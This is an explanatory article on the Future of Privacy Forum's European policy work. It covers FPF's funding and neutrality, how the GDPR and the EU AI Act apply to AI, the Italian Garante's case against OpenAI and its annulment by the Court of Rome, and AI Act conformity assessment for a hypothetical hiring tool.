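# The Future of Privacy Forum's European work on the EU AI Act and on GDPR enforcement against AI

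## FPF's Brussels office and the two laws it studies

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation that studies data protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence. The lawyer Christopher Wolf founded it in 2008. It has more than 220 member organisations and offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). Its European staff write mostly about two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others based on their risk. An AI product that handles information about people can fall under both laws.

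FPF had existed for about a decade before it opened an office in Brussels. In 2019 it had nearly 30 employees and 170 member companies, and had yet to open its European office, according to the IAPP (2019), the professional association for privacy officers. That October FPF made Robbert van Eijk, who had spent almost ten years at the Dutch data protection authority, its managing director for Europe. Bianca-Ioana Marcu, who used to run the annual Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference, now holds the post and leads the legal and policy team in Brussels (Future of Privacy Forum, *Bianca-Ioana Marcu*).

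Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, FPF's Vice President for Global Policy, is the main author of its European work and coordinates the Brussels office, along with FPF's offices and partners in Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi. Zanfir-Fortuna wrote a doctoral thesis on individuals' rights under EU data protection law and worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. FPF's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna* page also lists chapters on five GDPR articles in the Oxford University Press commentary on the regulation.

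The office publishes legal analysis, trains regulators and policymakers in technologies such as machine learning, and explains European law to an American audience. Every year it holds the Brussels Privacy Symposium with the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

### Members, money and the claim to neutrality

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) sells membership at published prices, charging $35,000 for a seat on its advisory board, $50,000 for its "Chair's Council" and $100,000 or more for the "Guardian" level. Start-ups and non-profits can join for $15,000. Advisory board members receive tracking of new legislation, staff training, a monthly briefing call and access to a network of senior privacy executives. Guardians can also consult FPF staff on their internal programmes or product reviews, and receive strategic guidance on public policy from FPF's leaders.

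The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) has a separate European council for members. The two higher membership levels include it, though members at the $50,000 level must choose between Europe and Asia Pacific. Advisory board members pay an additional fee to join. An older page, *FPF's presence in Europe*, mentions monthly calls with guests who include senior staff of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common positions. According to the same page, council members "have input into FPF activities in the EU", but FPF does not specify how much.

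FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote in February 2025 that over 90% of its funding comes from the private sector, in a statement added to FPF's *FPF no longer coordinates the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* (2024). "Private sector" could include private foundations as well as companies. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative support FPF's programme on young people's privacy, and the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy have given grants for work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are techniques for analysing data without exposing the people in it.

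*Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024* (Marcu, Rovilos and Şerban, 2024) describes FPF on its opening page as "an independent voice, maintaining neutrality in any discourse" in Europe. But the same page lists advising corporations among FPF's activities, and in its annual report FPF takes a mild policy position by calling itself "a public voice for balanced, technology-optimistic policy".

Criticism of FPF began at its launch, when the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, mocked a privacy group "funded and led by corporations" that had, in its view, betrayed their own customers' privacy. *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups* (Stoller, 2019, Bloomberg Law) reported that Google and Facebook had each given FPF $25,000 in 2018 and that both sat on its advisory board. FPF was then pressing for a US federal privacy law that would override state laws, and both companies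 wanted one too. FPF's spokesman, Nat Wood, answered that no single company provided a significant share of its support and that leading foundations supported it too.

Wood's answer addresses capture by one donor, and the amounts support it, since $25,000 is less than an advisory board seat costs today. It does not address dependence on companies as a class, which the membership model creates. Stoller showed that FPF and two of its donors wanted the same law, but not that the donations produced FPF's position.

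In 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked FPF from the opposite side. He wrote in a letter published by the committee (2025) that FPF presents itself as a mediator but that this "doesn't mean it lacks a point of view." Cruz listed comments on AI policy that FPF had sent to six federal bodies. He also accused FPF of renaming an old press release so that it no longer mentioned President Biden's executive order on AI. MLex's *US Senator Cruz attacks Future of Privacy Forum AI advocacy* (2025) quotes his claim that FPF's advocacy in the American states "mirrored strict EU-style AI regulations".

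Polonetsky had answered similar complaints in the February statement, some six weeks before the letter. He wrote that FPF was non-partisan and would stop supporting a working group of state lawmakers on AI so that misperceptions of the group would not attach to FPF. He also wrote that FPF "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states" and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States. FPF had thus taken a side in Washington on whether the law its Brussels office explains would work abroad, although that office professes neutrality in any discourse.

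Critics on the left and right both distrust FPF, but that does not make it balanced, and none of them examined its European publications. Those publications mostly describe legal texts, so readers can check them against the originals. The influence of FPF's corporate members is more likely to show in its choice of subjects. For example, its list of AI Act resources includes a compliance guide for companies but no guide for people subject to AI systems' decisions.

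FPF also has contacts at both the companies and the regulators involved in the cases it covers. The founding leadership council of its Center for Artificial Intelligence, launched in 2024, included executives from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. It also included Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which had ordered restrictions on OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023.

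### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name qualifies, and so can a photograph, a customer number or a remark about someone in an online forum. The definition applies whether or not the information is public, which matters to AI companies that collect training text from the web.

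Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. Under Article 3, the GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Article 6 provides six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the controller's "legitimate interests". Private AI developers lean heavily on legitimate interests, because they can't ask millions of strangers for consent. To rely on it, a developer must have a lawful and genuine interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Health, religion,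 political opinions and a few other kinds of information come under a stricter rule in Article 9, which prohibits their use unless a listed exception applies. (A pending bill, part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, would loosen both articles for AI.)

Individuals have the right to find out what data the controller holds about them and why, to have errors corrected, to have data erased in some circumstances, and to object to processing based on legitimate interests. These rights depend on the controller being able to locate a person's data, which is easy in a customer database and much harder in the parameters of a trained language model.

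Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

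Article 22's reach depends heavily on the word "solely". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A company may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on the final decision.

Independent national regulators, called data protection authorities, enforce the GDPR and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a company operates in several EU countries, the lead authority is the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment, usually its central administration in the EU. Ireland's regulator is therefore the lead authority for Meta and Google.

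The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot resolve an objection, the European Data Protection Board issues a decision that binds the lead authority. In urgent cases, other authorities may take provisional measures on their own for up to three months.

The rule applies only if the company has an establishment in the EU. A company without one has no lead authority, so each national regulator may act against it separately on its own territory. This is how the Garante could act against ChatGPT without waiting for another regulator.

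### The AI Act's categories

According to Jones and Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act*, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the EU's Official Journal published the text on 12 July 2024. Unlike the GDPR, which is built around personal data, the AI Act is built around products and their uses. Marcu and colleagues report that Laura Caroli, who worked on the negotiations as an adviser in the European Parliament, described the Act at FPF's 2024 symposium as mainly product safety legislation that became a "hybrid" as fundamental rights were added to the text.

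The AI Act sorts AI systems by use and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

| Category | Effect of the AI Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Article 5 bans it | Scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting |
| High-risk system | Provider and deployer must meet set requirements | Software that ranks job applicants |
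| System with transparency duties | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | A customer service chatbot |
| Minimal risk | Almost no specific duties | A spam filter |
| General-purpose model | Provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content | The language model behind ChatGPT |

Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, govern the quality of their data, and build in automatic logs. Before sale, they must also demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority, have fewer duties. An early objection,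 published by Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, was that the exceptions in this part of the law "could allow dangerous systems to elude regulation". For instance, a provider may conclude that a system in a listed area performs only a narrow procedural task and is therefore not high-risk.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A company that builds a recruitment product on such a model does not take on these duties merely by using it, but the product itself can be high-risk.

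An amendment to the AI Act, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the Act's core high-risk duties. *CADA*, a Future of Privacy Forum post on a later Commission proposal, explains that these duties will start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest, and in 2028 for AI safety components in products such as machinery. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025.

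### One recruitment tool under both laws

Suppose a retailer in France buys software that reads job applications, scores them and passes the best twenty to a manager. Under the GDPR, the retailer is a controller because it decides to use applicants' data for hiring. The vendor is a processor as long as it only follows the retailer's instructions. If it also uses the applications to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, and the exception for narrow tasks never covers systems that profile people, as this one does.

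Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor must complete the conformity assessment before it sells the tool. The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, tell applicants that the system is in use and assign competent staff to oversee it. The retailer must also use the vendor's documentation when it carries out the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

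The AI Act requires a design that allows people to oversee the system, but it does not require a person to consider each application. If the software rejects everyone below the top twenty and no one looks at the rest, the retailer may infringe Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, even if the tool has passed its conformity assessment. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. Having a manager approve every ranking without reading it would probably not fix this. The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning about heavy reliance on a score applies just as well to hiring.

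Different regulators would enforce the two laws, too. The data protection authority can act today on the automated rejections. The authority that France designates for the AI Act can enforce the high-risk requirements only from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Until then, an applicant would complain about this tool mainly under the GDPR.

### FPF's European publications on AI

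- May 2022: a report on court and regulator decisions about automated decision-making under the GDPR.
- 2023: *How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI*, a survey of investigations.
- November 2023, updated April 2025: a guide to conformity assessment, written with the compliance software company OneTrust.
- December 2024: the report of the Brussels Privacy Symposium on fitting the AI Act into the EU's other data laws.
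- 2026: *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series on prohibited practices that had reached eight posts by 7 April.
- 2026: *CADA*, on the Cloud and AI Development Act that the Commission proposed in June.

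## Data protection authorities as the first regulators of generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nearly twenty months before the EU published the AI Act. In the meantime, regulators who wanted to act against ChatGPT had to use existing laws. In August 2023, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of FPF argued in a short article, *How Data Protection Authorities are De Facto Regulating Generative AI*, that data protection authorities were doing so.

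Zanfir-Fortuna argues that data protection authorities could act on generative AI without waiting for a legislature to define artificial intelligence, because the technology relies on personal data. Developers train it on enormous amounts of material that includes personal data, and they collect more from users. Data protection law covers the use of personal data whatever the technology, so the authorities that enforce it already had investigators, the right to demand documents and, in the EU, the power to stop the processing.

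Data protection authorities have power over AI only where personal data is involved. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, they have no obvious ground to intervene. But text from the open web contains many names and remarks about people, so any company that trains a large language model on it has to take these authorities into account.

### The 2023 survey and its predecessor

Zanfir-Fortuna listed eight actions, all of them about OpenAI.

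| Body | Action by August 2023 |
|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | Ordered a halt to the processing of Italian users' data in March, then lifted the order |
| European Data Protection Board | Set up a task force on ChatGPT in April |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Opened an investigation in April, which three provinces later joined |
| Ibero-American network of authorities | Began a coordinated action in May |
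| Japan's authority | Warned OpenAI in June about sensitive data and missing notices in Japanese |
| Brazil's authority | Opened an investigation in July |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Opened an investigation in July |
| South Korea's authority | Fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $3,000, in July for not reporting a data breach |

Only Italy and South Korea had taken enforcement action, and Zanfir-Fortuna described even that as preliminary. The authorities shared many of the same concerns. They doubted that OpenAI had a legal ground for training on personal data or that it told people enough about this use. They also wanted to know how people could have data erased or false answers corrected, and how OpenAI protected children.

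The count of eight is generous, because two of the entries are groups of authorities that both include Spain's regulator, and another is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law because the United States has no general data protection statute. However, Zanfir-Fortuna looked only at OpenAI and so left out an earlier case that would have supported the argument. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante told Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data.

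The article is a survey from one month in 2023, so it omits later developments. For example, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The authorities' worldwide association, the Global Privacy Assembly, includes its own overview of enforcement against generative AI in its *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024).

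FPF had used a similar approach in a May 2022 report on automated decision-making by Sebastião Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna. They collected more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from across Europe and examined how each applied the GDPR. Their main finding was that the GDPR protected people even when a decision did not meet the threshold in Article 22, its rule on solely automated decisions, because courts and authorities applied the general duties of fairness, transparency and legal basis to the systems involved. That report drew on decided cases, whereas most of the investigations in the 2023 survey had barely begun.

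### The Garante's case against OpenAI

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards might also have been visible. The Garante learned of the fault from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its eventual fining decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

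On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order had four main grounds:

- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no apparent legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
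- Nothing checked users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

Although the leak drew the Garante's attention, all of these grounds concerned how OpenAI had built and launched the product. OpenAI responded to the order by suspending access from Italy.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI took nine measures, seven of them by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training and give people a way to object to the training. It also had to let them correct false information about themselves or, where that was technically impossible, have their data deleted. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations and had to choose between consent and legitimate interests. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, choosing legitimate interests, and the service returned to Italy.

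OpenAI made real changes, but they were uneven. It did not solve the problem of correcting false answers. It told the Garante that it was still researching the matter and pointed people to an email address and a form. Its new age gate asked for a date of birth, which a child could falsify. It did not choose an outside company to verify ages until September, when it picked Yoti, which would check identity documents or selfies. The last measure was a publicity campaign to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably used their data. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected.

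The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and adopted a €15 million fine on 2 November, which it announced on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training, had informed people poorly, had no age verification system and had not carried out the campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Guido Scorza, who sat on the founding council of FPF's AI centre alongside an OpenAI executive, was one of the four members who decided the case. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said it would appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

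On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum, which it did in May. Filing the appeal had already automatically suspended the order to run a new campaign.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. The judge, Damiana Colla, decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority by November 2024. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), therefore contains no finding on whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

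Colla accepted that the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024, because OpenAI then had no recognised establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. On 15 February 2024, however, Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment, and from that date the Irish regulator was OpenAI's lead authority.

The GDPR has no explicit rule for a change of this kind during a case. Colla turned to a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which says that a company that creates its main establishment during a proceeding benefits from the lead authority rule. The pending case then moves to the new lead authority, provided there has been no final decision. The Garante had not yet made a final decision in February 2024, so in the court's view it should have sent the file to Dublin.

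The Garante had split the case, sending Ireland the continuing infringements and keeping those that had ended before February 2024. It argued that the Board's opinion covered only continuing infringements. Colla rejected this because the Board had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which implies that it can arise with others. She added that otherwise a court would have to examine the substance of each infringement to determine who could investigate it, and several authorities could end up handling parts of the same case.

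The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of an infringement should govern it. Colla answered that the facts had changed but the law had not. The GDPR lets other authorities act in urgent or purely local cases, or when the lead authority declines a case, but she found that none of these exceptions applied. Several other European authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

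This reasoning is weakest for infringements that had already ended. In the paragraph with the word "mainly", the Board also explained that an infringement must last for some time for a change of establishment to occur during it. Colla read this as a remark about which cases are most common, but it fits the Garante's interpretation at least as well. The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing is a further difficulty, because it covers only processing in the context of a company's establishments in the EU, and in early 2023 no regulator had recognised any OpenAI establishment there.

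Christakis and Monga (2026) go further in *Establish, Then Escape?*, arguing that the ruling may leave no authority able to act. The court took the case from the Garante without showing that Ireland could punish conduct from before the Irish establishment existed. OpenAI, for instance, had to report the breach within 72 hours of 20 March 2023, but it incorporated its Irish company only on 24 March. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU establishment that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If one country recognised it as established there a month before a fine, every pending case elsewhere would end.

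The law firm ADVANT Nctm is less concerned. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the firm writes that the case file "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably take up the allegations. That is possible, but the Court of Rome did not decide the question, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation. It is unclear whether the Garante has done so. A timeline of the case in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, but this is only weak evidence that no appeal is pending. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė reported in December 2026 that the first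 generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice concerns a separate issue, the rights of press publishers when chatbots draw on their articles.

### Whether it was the only fine

Europe has issued more than one GDPR fine against generative AI. The broad claim that there was only one, and that it was overturned, followed the ruling and appears in the headline of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". But the Garante fined Luka €5 million over Replika in April 2025, two years after its emergency order against the company, as Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not* records. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Radiocor's *AI* lists poor information for users, a late impact assessment and weak safeguards for minors among the reasons.

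The claim does hold for the launch of ChatGPT. When the Cross-Border Data Forum article appeared in March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on that period, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations.

The Court of Rome's ruling helps companies that set up in the EU before a final decision, as OpenAI did. Its reasoning does not obviously undermine the Character.AI fine, because the Garante also faulted that company for appointing an EU representative late, and the GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an EU establishment.

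### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The authorities also had to settle whether the GDPR applies to a model once it has been trained. A language model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Users can still sometimes get it to reproduce passages of its training data, including names and contact details. If the model contains personal data, a company needs a legal basis just to store or run it, and people can ask for their data to be erased. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model itself, though it still applies to the training and to what users type.

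Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Ireland's regulator, then dealing with Meta's plans to train on Facebook and Instagram posts, asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. In its December 2024 opinion, the Board declined to give one answer for all models.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through a query, even by accident. The assessment must cover every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. In practice, the developer has to prove anonymity with records of how it chose and filtered its sources, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known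 extraction attacks. If the records do not prove anonymity, an authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests for training, provided they pass the usual necessity and balancing tests. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may impose a fine or, if that is proportionate, order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model. heise online's *EU data protection directive on AI* reported that bans remained possible. But if the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect its later use. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the training data.

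In January 2026 Zanfir-Fortuna read the opinion as a possible shift in what data protection law regulates, from items of data to models. This reading has some merit, since an authority that finds personal data in a model may have to act against the whole model. But although authorities now examine models, their power over them still depends on personal data. The Board's test is whether anyone can extract a particular person's data, and a model that passes falls outside the GDPR however harmful its other outputs are.

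The opinion is guidance rather than legislation, but it may still influence courts. The Court of Rome relied largely on an earlier opinion of the same kind when it annulled a €15 million fine.

### What the authorities changed

Zanfir-Fortuna's phrase has caught on among practitioners. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* describes the GDPR as "a de facto enforcement framework for AI". The record supports that description if regulating means getting companies to change their products.

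The Garante's 2023 orders are the clearest example, because OpenAI answered its demands one by one in a letter of 28 April, two days before the deadline. OpenAI challenged only the 2024 decision, so the 2023 orders were never annulled. The Cross-Border Data Forum article also credits pressure from regulators with getting OpenAI to set up in Europe. That is harder to show, because OpenAI incorporated its Irish company six days before the Garante's first order, though the pressure may have hastened the later steps.

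Ireland's data protection regulator got Meta and X to change how they trained AI without fining either company. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X gave a permanent undertaking before the court had to rule.

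The Garante has kept using emergency powers. According to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), in 2025 it restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek and a British Virgin Islands company whose app, Clothoff, makes fake nude images of real people.

The authorities have achieved much less in court. OpenAI complied with the first orders, X settled, and the Court of Rome decided only the question of competence. None of these cases produced a judgment on whether a company may train a language model on personal data from the web. For guidance on that question, developers have the Board's opinion and the terms that individual companies agreed with their regulators, though those terms do not bind competitors.

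Data protection authorities also have difficulty enforcing their decisions against companies outside the EU. Discussing the fines on the facial recognition company Clearview AI in Tech Policy Press' *Privacy regulators in 61 countries back enforcement against AI deepfakes*, Zanfir-Fortuna said that enforcement abroad is "virtually impossible without the support of local authorities". The Garante can order a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop using Italians' photographs, but it needs help from the authorities there to make the company obey.

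## Conformity assessment and the guide written with OneTrust

A conformity assessment is the process a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. EU law has long required one for machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, and manufacturers use the CE marking on such goods to declare that they have completed it. Most of these laws follow a common template, the New Legislative Framework, in which the law sets general requirements and technical standards supply the detail. Manufacturers check many products themselves, while independent bodies check some of the riskier ones.

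The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems, which must meet seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The method suits hiring software less well than lifts, because an engineer can test whether a lift's brake holds a given load, but there is no comparable test for whether a ranking of job applicants is fair enough.

FPF and OneTrust published the first edition of their guide to conformity assessments in November 2023. In *FPF and OneTrust Release Collaboration on Conformity Assessments*, FPF expected the AI Act to apply in late 2025. Because the EU was still negotiating the Act, the edition's infographic, FPF's *EU AIA Conformity Assessment* (2023), gave two competing tests for whether a listed use was high-risk. One excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory", and the other, from the Parliament, required a significant risk of harm.

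The April 2025 edition, *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), replaces those tests with the final text of Article 6 and updates most of the article numbers. It also covers newer law, such as a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the right to an explanation of automated decisions.

OneTrust shares the guide's copyright with FPF. OneTrust sells software for managing privacy, security and AI risks to more than 14,000 customers, so it benefits when companies take the AI Act seriously. The guide recommends no product, although its last page describes OneTrust's platform.

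### Whether a hiring tool needs an assessment

Serban and colleagues divide conformity assessment into four steps: determining whether a company needs an assessment, when to do it, who should do it, and whether the system meets the requirements. The software that scores job applications for a French retailer can serve as the example for each step.

The vendor must first establish that its product is an AI system, which Article 3 defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that has learned from past applications how to score new ones fits this definition, but a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as rejecting applicants without a driving licence, probably does not.

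The system must also be high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. Other systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use under one of eight areas. Recruitment, for example, is listed under the fourth area, employment.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk because they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of earlier human work, detect patterns in past decisions without influencing human judgment, or prepare for a later assessment. Serban and colleagues give these exceptions but omit the rule that systems that profile people never qualify. This omission is serious for hiring software because profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's likely performance at work. A vendor relying on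 the guide could wrongly argue that its scores merely prepare for the manager's assessment and that it needs no conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus did not change the profiling rule.

As the provider, the vendor is responsible for the assessment. Under Article 25, the retailer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the tool, for instance to offer it to franchisees. The guide does not mention that the Act lets the two companies allocate the obligations differently by contract.

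The retailer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the tool. A substantial modification is a change that the vendor did not plan for in its assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. Retraining the tool on the retailer's own past hires could qualify, because it might introduce a bias that the vendor did not test for. Adapting it to select employees for dismissal would qualify. If the tool continues to learn in ways that the vendor assessed and documented beforehand, it does not need a new assessment.

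Once the retailer has taken over as provider, the vendor must still help it comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. A vendor that refuses can now be fined.

The assessment must be complete before the tool goes on sale in the EU, or before its first use if a company built it for itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, national authorities can allow a system onto the market before its assessment is complete, but only for a limited period.

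### The seven requirements

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Test whether it marks down people with career breaks |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | Check that the training data includes enough older applicants |
| 11 | Write technical documentation and keep it current | Describe how the vendor trained and tested the scoring model |
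| 12 | Build in automatic logs | Record when the tool scored applications and what it produced |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Warn that the tool reads foreign qualifications poorly |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let the manager see and reverse rejections |
| 15 | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Prevent hidden text in a CV from raising its score |

These requirements contain few measurable thresholds. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Serban and colleagues point out that the Act does not define the "appropriate statistical properties" that datasets must have. The provider must choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, so two providers could tolerate different amounts of bias and both conclude that they comply.

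To test for bias, the vendor may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which the GDPR normally prohibits it from using. The AI Act allows the vendor to use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, but the vendor must delete it once it has corrected the bias. The guide cites Article 10(5) for this permission. The European Union has since moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, so the retailer could now run such tests too.

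### Internal control and notified bodies

The vendor of the hiring tool assesses its own product. Article 43 requires this procedure, called internal control, for the last seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The vendor checks that it has a quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the seven requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

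It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the tool and states that the vendor takes sole responsibility for it. Because the tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with the GDPR. The vendor keeps the declaration for ten years and adds the CE marking, which can be digital. The marking on a hiring tool therefore means that the vendor found its own product compliant, possibly without any review by a regulator.

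After the sale, the vendor must collect information on the tool's performance, partly from the retailer. If the vendor has reason to think the tool no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw or recall the tool and inform those affected.

Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces, face a stricter rule. According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between procedures, one of which is internal control. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Without these standards, or the common specifications that the Commission may adopt instead, the provider must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state.

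The provider submits its quality management system and technical documentation to the notified body. If both pass, the notified body issues a certificate for a limited period. The body then audits the provider periodically, must approve any change that could affect compliance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

A public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Serban and colleagues suggest at one point that these authorities' systems generally need an outside assessment, but their table correctly lists non-biometric law enforcement systems under internal control.

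### Standards, sandboxes and vehicles

Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and Serban and colleagues expected drafts by 30 April 2025. The standards were still late in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Official Journal version of the Omnibus, cited the delay as a reason for amending the Act. It is unclear whether the Commission has published any references since.

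The vendor of the hiring tool can use internal control without standards, but it must work out for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate. The provider of a biometric system will need a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications are available when the rules start to apply.

Serban and colleagues write that a system also gains a presumption of conformity when it successfully leaves a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. FPF repeated the claim more cautiously when it announced the guide. The Act does not support the claim, because Article 57(7) only requires authorities and notified bodies to take the sandbox's exit report "positively into account", with a view to speeding up the assessment to a reasonable extent. A vendor with a favourable report still has to demonstrate compliance, whereas under a presumption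 an authority would need grounds to dispute it. The guide correctly describes the effect of exit reports in the sentence after its claim, but its closing summary repeats the error.

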